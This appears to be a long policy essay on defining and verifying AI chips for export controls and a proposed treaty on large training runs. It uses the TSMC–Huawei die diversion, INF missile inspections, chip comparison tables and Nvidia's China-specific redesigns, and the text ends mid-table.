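In 2023 and 2024 TSMC made a die for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, on a 7-nanometre-class process (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC says it cannot guarantee*). According to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026), Sophgo ordered the die as if for its own products and passed it on to Huawei. TSMC couldn't legally supply Huawei, which is on a US trade blacklist, because TSMC's machines contain American technology.

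Estimates of the number of dies vary. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told Reuters (2025) that TSMC had made nearly three million, close to SemiAnalysis' figure. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) reports a CSIS estimate of more than two million. At about 60 dies per wafer, 2.9 million dies would fill some 48,000 wafers, so the committee's valuation of roughly $500 million implies a little over $10,000 per wafer. TSMC ships more than ten million wafers a year, so the diversion was less than 1% of a year's output.

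In October 2024 TechInsights, an outside laboratory in Canada, took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. The die's design matched the one that Sophgo had ordered. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. In November the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips of 7 nanometres or below that could be used for AI. In January 2025 the department put Sophgo on the blacklist and introduced the foundry rule.

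TSMC said that it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and was cooperating with the investigation. In April 2025 Reuters reported that the company might have to pay a fine of $1 billion or more. That amount is consistent with the committee's estimate of $500 million in sales, since the law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the sales.

TSMC dies continued to appear in Huawei's chips after TSMC had stopped making them. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples of the newer 910C, along with an older type of HBM. In December 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable". In August 2026 the committee still called the penalty "potential", so the case apparently remained unresolved nearly two years after the teardown.

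American lawmakers also worried that it could happen again. In June 2026 two senators asked for tighter rules on foundries that make custom chips for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies (Nellis, 2026, *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers*). The House committee feared that chipmakers might think the foundry rule had lapsed when the government stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. In August it urged the Bureau of Industry and Security to make clear that the foundry rule still applied.

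TSMC had the complete design file and a legal duty not to make such a chip for China without a licence, but it still made millions of dies without recognising where they would end up. The memory marker couldn't have helped, because the dies left TSMC unpackaged and were joined to their HBM stacks elsewhere. TSMC could, however, have found the matrix hardware in the design. Heim said the design was for AI, and that TSMC therefore should not have made the chip for a company headquartered in China.

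The Sophgo case is therefore weak evidence that AI dies are hard to recognise, and much stronger evidence that a foundry may not look closely at what a paying customer orders. Sophgo mainly deceived TSMC about who the dies were for. Unlike TSMC, inspectors under a treaty that tracks every AI chip wouldn't need to know the real customer. They would only have to recognise the design, provided they saw it. The teardown did identify the die, but only after Huawei had received enough of them for more than a million chips.

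### Missiles at the factory gate

Inspectors have faced a similar problem with missiles. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile. The factory in Votkinsk that had assembled the SS-20 went on assembling the SS-25. The two missiles' first stages looked alike from the outside, and the SS-25 left the factory in a closed canister that could have held an SS-20.

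American inspectors lived beside the factory and watched its gates around the clock from 1988 to 2001. They ignored any vehicle too small to hold a missile. They could weigh and measure the larger ones, and from 1990 they used an x-ray machine to measure part of the missile inside its canister. Up to eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened. The inspectors had no right to enter the factory, as Scher and colleagues note.

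Even this limited access led to problems in early 1990, when the two governments disagreed about how to operate the x-ray machine and the Soviets sent several missiles out without a scan. Still, Baker finds no known major failure in the monitoring of the INF Treaty or the later treaties on long-range missiles. Russia later violated the INF Treaty with a cruise missile from a different manufacturer, after the inspectors had left Votkinsk. The United States accused Russia about five years after the missile's development began, but Baker thinks it probably still discovered the violation before Russia had gained a substantial advantage.

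Inspectors could use much the same method at a packaging plant. The inspectors at Votkinsk did not need the SS-25's blueprints, because the governments had agreed on one physical difference and a machine to measure it. For chips, that difference could be the presence of HBM. Inspectors at the gate could x-ray packages for memory stacks, open a few at random and let the rest through, without learning anything about the processor's circuits.

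The method works much less well at a foundry, partly because chips are so small. A standard carrying case holds 25 wafers, or about 1,500 dies the size of an H100. That is nearly a hundred times the draft treaty's limit, so even a small vehicle could carry enough chips to matter. TSMC also makes more than ten million wafers a year, enough to fill over 1,000 such cases a day, while Votkinsk produced at most a few missiles a week.

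The inspectors at Votkinsk also had only two missiles to tell apart, and neither design changed much. Chip inspectors would have to keep up with new designs every month, from companies that never signed the treaty. Above all, an unpackaged die has no HBM for an x-ray to detect, and the x-ray machines at a factory gate can't show its matrix units. Inspectors would have to go inside the foundry and examine wafers, masks and design files, which is more access than the Soviet Union gave inspectors at Votkinsk.

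## Chips that fall between the categories

HBM and matrix hardware easily separate Rubin from the A19 Pro, but other products are harder to classify. The table below applies the two markers to eight of them. A product meets the memory marker if it has any HBM, and the matrix marker if its TPP is at least 1,600, the lowest figure in entry 3A090. The TPP figures are based on the makers' published speeds for dense matrices, or half the sparse speed where a maker gives only that. The figures for the Mac Studio, the Xeon Max and the Alveo V80 are estimates.

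| Product | HBM | Matrix hardware | TPP | Main use | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090, gaming card | No | Tensor cores | 6,704 | Games | Matrix marker gives a false alarm |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | No | Tensor cores | 8,000 | AI and graphics in data centres | Memory marker misses it |
| Nvidia DGX Spark, desktop | No | Tensor cores | 2,000 | Developing and running AI models | Memory marker misses it |
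| Apple Mac Studio with M3 Ultra, desktop | No | Neural engine | 1,500 | Video, design, programming | Both markers correct |
| Nvidia Jetson T5000, robot processor | No | Tensor cores | 4,140 | Running AI models in robots | Markers disagree |
| Intel Xeon Max 9480, supercomputer CPU | 64 GB | Matrix unit in each core | 1,700 | Scientific simulation | Both give a false alarm |
| AMD Alveo V80, programmable card | 32 GB | Multipliers that the buyer connects | 500 | Networking, finance, sensor data | Memory marker gives a false alarm |
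| Broadcom Jericho4, network chip | Yes | None | 0 | Routing data-centre traffic | Memory marker gives a false alarm |

If a chip needs both markers to count as an AI chip, the test flags only the Xeon Max, a general-purpose processor for scientists. If either marker is enough, the test flags everything except the Mac Studio.

The Xeon Max has HBM because simulations of weather or nuclear physics read a lot of data and do little arithmetic on each byte. Intel also built a small matrix unit into each of its 56 cores. Performance density classifies the chip better than either HBM or matrix units do. Its four dies cover nearly 1,600 square millimetres, so its performance density at base clock speed is only about 1.1, below every threshold in entry 3A090.

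The Jericho4 uses HBM to hold data when a network link is congested. The Alveo V80 is harder to judge because its buyer decides how to connect its circuits after purchase. An inspector can count its multipliers but can't know what the buyer will use them for.

Scher and colleagues do specify a *large* capacity of HBM. A minimum of 80 GB, the amount in an H100, would exclude the Xeon Max and the Alveo V80, and almost certainly the Jericho4. It would still not cover the RTX PRO 6000, which has no HBM but has more than half the TPP of an H100.

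The main use of a chip can also be unclear, as with Nvidia's Jetson T5000. Robots use it to run neural networks without relying on a data centre, and Nvidia sells a closely related processor for self-driving cars. The T5000 is an AI chip by the usual definition, but there is little reason for a treaty against large training runs to cover every robot and car. The draft treaty allows exceptions for self-driving vehicles, but these apply to training runs, not to the chips in the cars.

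### Why gaming cards resemble AI chips

A gaming card computes the colour of more than eight million pixels for each frame of a 4K game. It can calculate most of them independently, so GPU designers fill the chip with thousands of small cores that work at the same time. Neural networks also run well on this design, and researchers were training them on gaming cards before Nvidia made any chip especially for AI.

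Nvidia introduced tensor cores in a data-centre chip in 2017 and added them to gaming cards a year later. Games now use them to run a neural network that enlarges a small image or generates frames between those the GPU has drawn. Removing the tensor cores would therefore make the cards worse at running games.

Some gaming cards and data-centre cards contain the same die. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, and the RTX PRO 6000, a server card, both use a die called GB202, which has 192 blocks of cores. Nvidia switches on 170 of them in the RTX 5090 and 188 in the RTX PRO 6000, which also has 96 GB of memory instead of 32. Two neighbouring dies on a wafer can end up in different products, depending partly on how many faulty blocks each one has.

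The H100 has its own die. Only a small part of it can draw graphics, and it lacks the ray-tracing hardware that gaming cards use to simulate light. An inspector could tell from a photograph of the die that it was not a gaming GPU, but could not tell the RTX 5090 from the RTX PRO 6000 this way, because those two use the same die.

A gaming card is still worse than an AI chip for use in a large AI system. The RTX 5090 has less than half the memory of an H100 and can send only about 64 GB/s to other cards, compared with the H100's 450 GB/s. These limits matter a great deal for a large model spread across hundreds of cards, though they matter little for a small model that fits on one.

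### "Designed or marketed" for data centres

US export rules distinguish products with similar hardware by the maker's intent. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 if they were "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters". It wanted to keep the new, broader thresholds from catching a growing number of ordinary chips.

The effect is clearest with the L4, Nvidia's small data-centre card, and the RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card with the same type of die. The gaming card is faster, with a TPP of about 2,600 to the L4's 1,900. Both exceed the TPP and density thresholds in the second row of 3A090.a, but the rule covers only the L4.

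Gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, such as the one in the RTX 5090, don't get the exemption. The 2023 rule gave them a lighter procedure instead. For a sale to China, the exporter had to have a written purchase order, notify the bureau and wait up to 25 days for an answer. It could not use this route for military buyers. (Nvidia has also made slower versions of its top gaming cards for China.)

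These chips remain in the same legal class as the H100, 3A090.a. The class still matters because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) applies the guidance to chips in that class and to products that contain them.

The rule doesn't define what counts as designing or marketing a chip for data centres. Corrections in April 2024 left the phrase unchanged, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule for October 17 Advanced Semiconductor and Semiconductor Manufacturing*. The corrections do require exporters to include in a notification the chip's TPP, its performance density, and a data sheet or other document showing its design goal and how the company markets it. They also require officials to consider licence applications for non-data-centre chips case by case instead of presuming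 a refusal.

In *SIA Comments on Corrections and Clarifications IFR* (2024), the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, asked the bureau to define a data centre more precisely, as a facility that gives shared access to applications and data and has computing power above a set level. This definition would separate large sites that train AI models from the many smaller places that only run them. The association also asked for an exemption for mass-market chips, modelled on an existing one for software that anyone can buy from a shop.

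A mass-market test would be easier to apply than a test of intent, because an official can see whether shops stock a product. It would also exempt the RTX 5090 and every faster gaming card after it, no matter who bought them in bulk.

An intent test can treat two identical dies differently, which no physical measurement can do. It spares millions of gamers, and it is easy to apply to a company that advertises openly. Nvidia, for example, would struggle to sell data-centre cards without marketing them to data centres.

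But buyers don't always use a chip as its maker intended. Nvidia's licence for its gaming drivers has prohibited most data-centre use since 2017, yet small AI companies have run servers full of gaming cards. Workshops in China have reportedly moved the GPUs and memory from RTX 4090 gaming cards onto slimmer boards that fit side by side in a server.

The test is even weaker at a foundry, where GB202 dies have not yet become products marketed for a particular use. A government that wanted to make AI chips secretly would not advertise them, and could tell inspectors they were gaming GPUs. Inspectors would have to track such dies until the maker had built them into cards, and then decide whether to track the cards.

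### Regulating quantity instead

Scher and colleagues concede that there "isn't a bright line" around AI chips, but they avoid some of these problems by limiting how much computing power anyone may have in one place. Their draft treaty defines AI chips very broadly. The definition includes GPUs, TPUs and neural processors, and may include hardware that was "not originally designed for AI uses" but that someone could repurpose.

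The unit of the rule is the covered chip cluster. A set of chips is covered if it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents in either of two ways:

- combined TPP above 253,184, which is 16 × 15,824
- combined "accelerator memory" above 1,280 GB, which is 16 × 80 GB

Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, the links between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or they work together over any network. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Their examples of covered clusters include a pod of 32 Google Trillium TPUs and every supercomputer. The owner of a covered cluster must keep it in a declared facility open to inspectors.

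The memory limit is meant to stop a developer from splitting an illegal training run among many small sites. A site can work for longer without contacting the others if it can hold the whole model. Common training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 1,280 GB is enough for a model with about 80 billion parameters.

It takes 38 RTX 5090 gaming cards to exceed the rule's computing limit (253,184 ÷ 6,704 ≈ 37.8) and 41 to exceed its memory limit, because 40 cards reach it exactly (1,280 ÷ 32 = 40). The next table shows the same calculation for other products, counting all the memory that the GPU or other accelerator normally uses.

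| Product | Memory each (GB) | Units to exceed computing limit | Units to exceed memory limit | H100-equivalents at the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 32 | 38 | 41 | 17.4 |
| AMD MI325X | 256 | 13 | 6 | 7.9 |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | 96 | 32 | 14 | 7.1 |
| Nvidia Jetson T5000 | 128 | 62 | 11 | 2.9 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 | 127 | 11 | 1.4 |
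| Apple Mac Studio, 512 GB version | 512 | 169 | 3 | 0.3 |

Three Mac Studios with the largest memory that Apple offered in 2025 would exceed the memory limit but have less than a third of the computing power of one H100. A film studio could own that many without training a model. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, at a realistic but optimistic efficiency, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations, the level at which the treaty requires monitoring. At the same efficiency, the three Macs would need more than a year to reach that level and over a century to reach the prohibited 10²⁴.

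The draft says hobbyists won't cross its limit by accident, partly because 16 H100s cost around $500,000. At the launch price of $1,999 each, 38 RTX 5090 gaming cards offer the same TPP for about $76,000. The three Mac Studios cost about $28,500. Few individuals would spend either sum, but a gaming café might have 38 good cards and a small company might have three large desktops.

### What counts as accelerator memory

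The answer for desktops depends on the meaning of "accelerator memory", which Article II of the draft doesn't define. In an H100, the term clearly means the HBM in the package. If it means HBM everywhere, no number of gaming cards, desktops or RTX PRO 6000s can exceed the memory limit. They would come under the rule only through their computing power.

A second reading covers any memory that mainly serves the accelerator, which adds the GDDR on graphics cards. Whether it covers the desktops' memory is unclear, because the main processor and the GPU share memory in a Mac Studio or a DGX Spark. Apple's software normally lets the GPU use about three quarters of a Mac Studio's memory. If only that share counts, four Mac Studios are needed to exceed the limit instead of three.

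The broadest reading includes all memory that an accelerator can reach. Nvidia's standard server with eight H100s has 640 GB of HBM and another 2,000 GB of ordinary memory for its main processors, which the GPUs can also read, though much more slowly. On this reading, one such server exceeds the memory limit even though it has only half the permitted number of H100s. In the same office, 81 phones with 16 GB each would also exceed the limit if phone chips with neural processors count as AI chips.

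Setting a minimum level of computing power would remove most of these odd results. If the memory limit applied only to clusters with at least four H100-equivalents, it would exempt the small groups of desktops and robots in the table but still cover six MI325Xs or 14 RTX PRO 6000s. The drafters would have to accept that somebody could then spread a slow training run across many groups of desktops.

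### Why a cluster rule doesn't help at the factory

A cluster rule is practical for a data-centre operator, who can add up what is in the building. The owner of one gaming card has nothing to declare, and nobody has to decide whether that card is an AI chip. Inspectors at a declared site can count the machines and check their specifications. The rule also matches the danger fairly well, since training a leading model takes many chips working together.

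Chips at the foundry don't yet have an owner or a location, so nobody can tell whether a particular GB202 die will be used alone in someone's home or with hundreds of others in a warehouse. Adding up the foundry's output doesn't help either, because just two wafers of iPhone processors would exceed the limit.

But inspectors have to track every new AI chip until someone installs it in a declared cluster, so the drafters still need the distinction between AI chips and ordinary chips that they avoided in Article II.

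One solution is to set a TPP limit and track every chip above it. With a limit of 4,800, somebody would need at least 53 untracked chips to build a covered cluster. With a limit of 1,600, they would need at least 159. The lower limit makes secret clusters harder to build, but it means tracking many more gaming cards, including the RTX 4070 Ti, as well as robot processors.

The draft has a weaker safeguard for chips outside declared clusters. Governments must make "reasonable efforts" to watch for sales above one H100-equivalent and for new clusters. A single RTX 5090 is 0.42 of an H100-equivalent, so a sale of two cards falls below that threshold and a sale of three exceeds it. Someone could buy the 38 cards for a cluster by getting two from each of 19 shops, and no sale would exceed the threshold.

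### Could pooled gaming cards matter?

Most verification proposals focus on AI chips and leave consumer hardware for later. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer GPUs from their analysis, but they warn that dangerous work could move to these GPUs as new training methods reduce the communication needed between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a state could secretly split a large training run across sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

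Better algorithms would make the problem worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At the efficiency they assume for the H100s, one RTX 5090 would need about 76 years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After four years of such progress, the same result would take 81 times fewer operations, or about 11 months on one card, if the model fit in its memory. They say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that doing so would be morally undesirable in any case. Their draft restricts research into better algorithms partly to avoid having to choose whether to monitor them.

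Until September 2022, people used millions of gaming cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, often in warehouses. This shows that people can gather the hardware and power to pool gaming cards on a huge scale. But we can learn little from mining about how well the cards would train a large model, because cards that train a model have to exchange results constantly, while each card in a mine can work almost alone.

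The usual reply is that a pool large enough to matter would be noticed. Koopmanschap and Barten find this mostly true for unconcealed sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. Reaching that size would take about 23,600 RTX 5090s, which together draw nearly 14 megawatts at full power and need conspicuous cooling equipment. In one test they cite, software that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Even a large site could pass for a cryptocurrency mine. US officials have identified 137 of these, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts.

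Much smaller pools could still break the draft treaty's limits. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling looks like ordinary air conditioning. Matching that capacity would take 236 RTX 5090s, which cost about $470,000 at their launch price. If they ran as efficiently as Scher and colleagues assume for H100s, they would reach the prohibited 10²⁴ operations in about four months. The slow links between them would probably make this take considerably longer, but the pool would still have time to finish before anyone noticed its electricity use. Sales records and informants would be more likely to expose it.

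## Chips redesigned to stay below the limits

When a rule defines an AI chip by numerical limits, designers know which numbers to stay below. The United States has defined restricted chips this way since October 2022, and each time it has tightened the limits, Nvidia has responded with products made for China. Nvidia had a strong reason to, since sales there brought in $17 billion, or 13% of its revenue, in its 2025 financial year.

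### Slower links in the A800 and H800

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached both of two limits. One was a computing speed of 4,800, calculated in much the same way as today's TPP. The other was a total data rate of 600 GB/s, counting both directions, over the chip's links to anything except memory. Nvidia's main data-centre GPU at the time, the A100, had a TPP of 4,992 and direct links to other GPUs of exactly 600 GB/s. A designer could avoid the restriction by keeping a chip below either limit.

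Nvidia slowed the links between its chips. By November 2022 it was selling the A800, an A100 with links of 400 GB/s and the same computing speed and memory. The rule also covered chips that could be reprogrammed to exceed the limits, but Nvidia said the A800 could not be. In March 2023 it followed with the H800, an H100 whose links ran at 400 GB/s instead of 900. The H800's TPP of 15,824 was more than three times the limit on computing speed, but Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence because its links were slow enough.

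Chinese designers who used TSMC tried the same thing. Biren, a GPU company in Shanghai, had advertised links of 640 GB/s for its best chip, but changed the figure on its website to 576 GB/s after the rule came out.

Slower links matter most in training. An H800 would need about 0.7 seconds to send one round of corrections for a model with 70 billion parameters, compared with 0.3 for an H100. Engineers can avoid much of this delay by sending data while the chips are calculating. The limit affected only the links between GPUs in the same server, because the network between servers was already much slower.

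The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about 57 days, which showed how little the chip had lost. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 blocks of cores on each chip to move data, though they would have needed some of these on H100s too. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times the level that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty prohibits.

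### The H20 and the limits of 2023

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the limit on links and introduced the current thresholds for TPP and performance density. The A800, which Nvidia had sold for about a year, and the H800 were both over the new TPP limit of 4,800, so their slower links no longer exempted them.

Within a month, the press had reported details of three new Nvidia chips for China. Each fell just below a threshold in entry 3A090.b, which covers the lower of the two classes of restricted chips.

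| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Threshold it stayed below |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 and density of 3.2 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

The L2 was a slower version of the L4, the small data-centre card that the new rule covered. The H20 used the same large die as the H100 with most of its computing power switched off. The large die helped the H20 stay below the limits by keeping its performance density low.

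The H20 is 85% slower at computing than the H100, a much bigger reduction than the H800's. But the 2023 thresholds did not cover links or memory, so Nvidia restored the link speed to 900 GB/s and gave the chip more memory and higher memory bandwidth than the H100.

This made the H20 a poor chip for training. DeepSeek's 57-day run would have taken about a year on the same number of H20s, going by rated speed alone.

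For running models, the comparison depends on how many people the chip serves at once. Running a model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits, the H20 can produce up to 57 tokens per second for a single user, compared with the H100's 48. As more users share each reading of the weights, the H20 runs out of computing speed first:

- time to read the weights once: 70 GB ÷ 4,000 GB/s = 17.5 milliseconds
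- time to calculate one token for each of *n* users: *n* × 140 billion operations ÷ 296 trillion per second = *n* × 0.47 milliseconds

The second figure overtakes the first at about 37 users. At about 44 users the H20 and the H100 are equally fast, and with several hundred users the H100 is more than six times faster. The H100 is also faster at reading long prompts, and would take 0.7 seconds to read one of 10,000 tokens, compared with 4.7 seconds for the H20.

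In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit in a way that still enabled AI, she would control it "the very next day". Analysts estimated Nvidia sold about a million H20s in 2024. The government acted against the H20 in April 2025, eighteen months after the rule the chip was designed to satisfy.

### The memory limits of 2025

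In a letter to Nvidia, the government imposed the licence requirement on the H20 and on other chips that matched its memory or link bandwidth. It did not publish a new threshold. In May 2025 the investment bank Jefferies estimated the cap on memory bandwidth at 1,700 to 1,800 GB/s. Later press reports put it at 1,400 GB/s.

Nvidia's next product for Chinese data centres, the RTX 6000D, supports the lower figure. It used GDDR, the memory in gaming cards, instead of HBM, and reportedly had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s. At that bandwidth it could produce at most 20 tokens per second for one user of the same model, about a third as many as the H20.

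The RTX 6000D sold badly when it came out in September 2025. This suggests that limits on both computing speed and memory leave little worth buying, but Chinese companies had other reasons not to buy it. Some were waiting to see whether they could buy H20s again, since the US government had promised Nvidia licences in July. Smuggled RTX 5090s were also cheaper. Then China's internet regulator told large companies to stop buying the card.

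### Gaming cards made for China

Gaming cards were also redesigned to stay below the limits, although the rules weren't written with gamers in mind. The RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card in 2023, has a TPP of about 5,285, which exceeded the new limit of 4,800. In December 2023 Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D in China, with fewer cores and a TPP of about 4,707. Raising its clock speed by 2% would put it over the limit.

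For the RTX 5090 D, released in January 2025, Nvidia kept all the cores and memory of the RTX 5090 and slowed only the matrix units. This cut its TPP from 6,704 to 4,750. After the H20 letter, the card's memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s was above the reported cap. In August 2025 Nvidia released a second version with 24 GB of memory instead of 32 and a bandwidth of 1,344 GB/s.

These cards are also evidence of how the limits affect gamers and chipmakers. Nvidia said the RTX 4090 D was about 5% slower than the RTX 4090 in demanding games, and the first RTX 5090 D ran most games as fast as the RTX 5090. Chinese gamers therefore lost little speed, though the second version of the RTX 5090 D had a quarter less memory. Nvidia had to design, test and sell three extra products, and a smaller company might have given up the market instead.

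All three cards have performance densities above 5.92, so none would have been exempt as a data-centre product. They depend on the exemption for chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 is a full-performance chip, with the same TPP as the H100 and more memory bandwidth. Its TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20, whose sale to China the government had stopped eight months earlier.

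Under the rule that followed in January, a chip qualifies for review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. A designer can't make up for exceeding one limit by cutting the other figure, which was possible under the 2022 rule.

The limits also came after the products. The rule names AMD's MI325X alongside the H200, and officials seem to have drawn the lines just above it. A designer might try to use the remaining room between the H200 and the limits, but other conditions in the Federal Register text make a special version for China almost pointless:

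- The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
- The total computing power exported to China may be at most half of what American customers have received in the same product. A version sold only in China would have an allowance of zero.
- The exporter has to explain any change in the chip's specifications since its launch.

The independent laboratory that checks the exporter's figures must test the chip in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale. Its benchmarks could still miss matrix units that the maker has switched off. This risk is small for the H200, because Nvidia sells the same chip openly elsewhere and has nothing to hide. The same tests would give a treaty inspector much less assurance that a supposedly weak chip really is weak.

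Testing in the United States also adds expense. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to cross the Pacific twice, and *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that they would presumably incur a 25% tariff when they arrive for testing.

*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. Together, these would have about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make in 2026. The rule therefore does little to keep AI hardware out of China, even though its numerical limits are the hardest yet to design around.

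### The position in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security has since changed who needs a licence, but apparently not which chips qualify for review. In May 2026 it published guidance confirming that companies headquartered in China need a licence for restricted chips even when they operate abroad, a requirement first introduced in November 2023 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Neither the Bureau's summary of the November 2026 rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of the rule's main changes mentions the limits of 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s. The 2023 thresholds also remain in place.

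The November rule dealt with a way around the limits that needed no redesign. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, the bureau had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore use chips it could not have bought, as long as they were in a foreign data centre. Supplying chips for this purpose on a large scale now requires a licence.

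China's government has restricted the H200 more tightly than the American limits do. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came only in August 2026. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. IFP puts the price for Chinese orders at about $27,000 per H200, so this would be roughly 89,000 H200s. In November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips and had no current plans to resume, but gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were in storage in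 Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

### Whether numerical limits work

The next table compares each export version with the chip or card it came from. The changes in computing speed refer to TPP.

| Export version | Original | Computing speed | Link bandwidth | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | Same | −33% | Same |
| H800 | H100 | Same | −56% | Same |
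| H20 | H100 | −85% | Same | +19% |
| RTX 4090 D | RTX 4090 | −11% | Same | Same |
| RTX 5090 D | RTX 5090 | −29% | Same | Same |
| RTX 5090 D, second version | RTX 5090 | −29% | Same | −25% |

This history can be read as evidence that numerical markers fail. Nvidia needed only a month or two to bring out the A800 or to plan the H20, while the government needed a year or more to respond to each. Nvidia reduced only what the rule at the time measured, kept everything else and, in the H20, improved the memory. The H800 was good enough to train one of the best models of its time.

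The other reading is that the markers work if regulators combine several and revise them quickly. The table gives some support for this. The H800 lost almost nothing that mattered under the 2022 rule, but the 2023 rule forced Nvidia to give up most of the H20's usefulness for training. When the government added a limit on memory bandwidth, Nvidia's next data-centre card lost its HBM and most of its speed at generating text.

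How a rule combines its limits also matters. Suppose the United States had restricted any chip that reached a TPP of 4,800, links of 600 GB/s *or* a memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s. The A800 and H800 would have been restricted for their computing speed and memory bandwidth, and the H20 for its links and memory bandwidth. Regulators had the first two limits in 2022, and those alone would have caught all three chips if reaching either one had been enough to restrict a chip.

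But a rule that restricts a chip for exceeding any one limit also produces more false alarms. This rule would restrict the RTX 5090, an ordinary gaming card, for both its computing speed and its memory. Regulators would then have to exempt gaming cards by their purpose, which has the problems of an intent test, or accept that makers would keep producing slower cards to avoid the rule.

The second reading is better supported, at least for a treaty aimed at training. Its weak point is that the limits must be revised quickly, which the United States has not managed even though a single agency can change the rule without asking other countries. Treaty members would have to agree on each change, and some might have companies that profited from the delay. A treaty could avoid part of this problem by letting a technical body adjust the limits without new negotiations.

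The 2026 relaxation provides little evidence about the markers themselves, because the government could still tell an H200 from an H20 and chose to allow the faster chip.

### Why a treaty would be harder to design around

Export limits separate strong AI chips from weaker ones, so a designer can get below them with a small change. A treaty needs to separate AI chips from phone and PC processors, and the difference there is much larger. An H100 would have to lose 90% of its computing speed to fall below a TPP of 1,600, and it would still have HBM. The A800, H800 and H20 all kept their HBM, so an inspector who looked only for HBM stacks would have recognised each one as an AI chip.

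Inspectors at the foundry would also have an advantage over export officials, who judge the finished product. The A800, H800 and H20 used the same dies as the chips they replaced, and Nvidia reduced their capabilities after the wafers were finished. An inspector who counted the matrix units in the design file would have found as many for an H20 as for an H100. To avoid this, Nvidia would have had to design a new die and pay for new masks. But the same count would not distinguish an RTX 5090 from the slower versions made for China, so regulators would lose the easiest way to exempt gaming cards.

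Makers would also have less incentive to stay below the limit if a treaty let them keep selling AI chips to monitored data centres. Under export controls, a chip just over the limit may lose its whole Chinese market, while one just under it can be sold to any ordinary civilian customer there. Nvidia expected to write off $5.5 billion when the controls expanded to cover the H20. Under such a treaty, a chip over the limit would lose only the customers who can't or won't accept monitoring. Its maker would also bear the cost of inspections, but hardly any maker would give up 85% of a chip's speed to avoid them.

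This incentive would remain. A maker whose chip is close to the limit might cut the chip's speed by a few per cent, as Nvidia did with the RTX 4090 D, to sell it to small businesses and home users without paperwork. The incentive would be much stronger if the treaty capped or banned the production of new AI chips, because companies could then freely sell only chips below the limit.

Governments that want to train models in secret don't need a chip that can compete commercially, so they could accept a slow, expensive one if inspectors ignored it. With chips like the H20, they would need about 6,700 to match the computing speed of 1,000 H100s, plus the factory output to make them and the electricity to run them.

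## How new chip designs weaken both markers

Chip designs also move away from the two markers even when nobody is trying to avoid a rule. HBM is expensive and scarce, and companies now run trained models on such a large scale that some designers make chips only for that purpose. Meanwhile, makers of phones, laptops and cars keep adding AI hardware to ordinary products.

### AI chips without HBM

All the chips in this table are AI chips, and none of them uses HBM.

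| Chip | Memory | Status in late 2026 | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 GB on the die | In production | None |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB on the die | On sale since 2024 | Trains large models |
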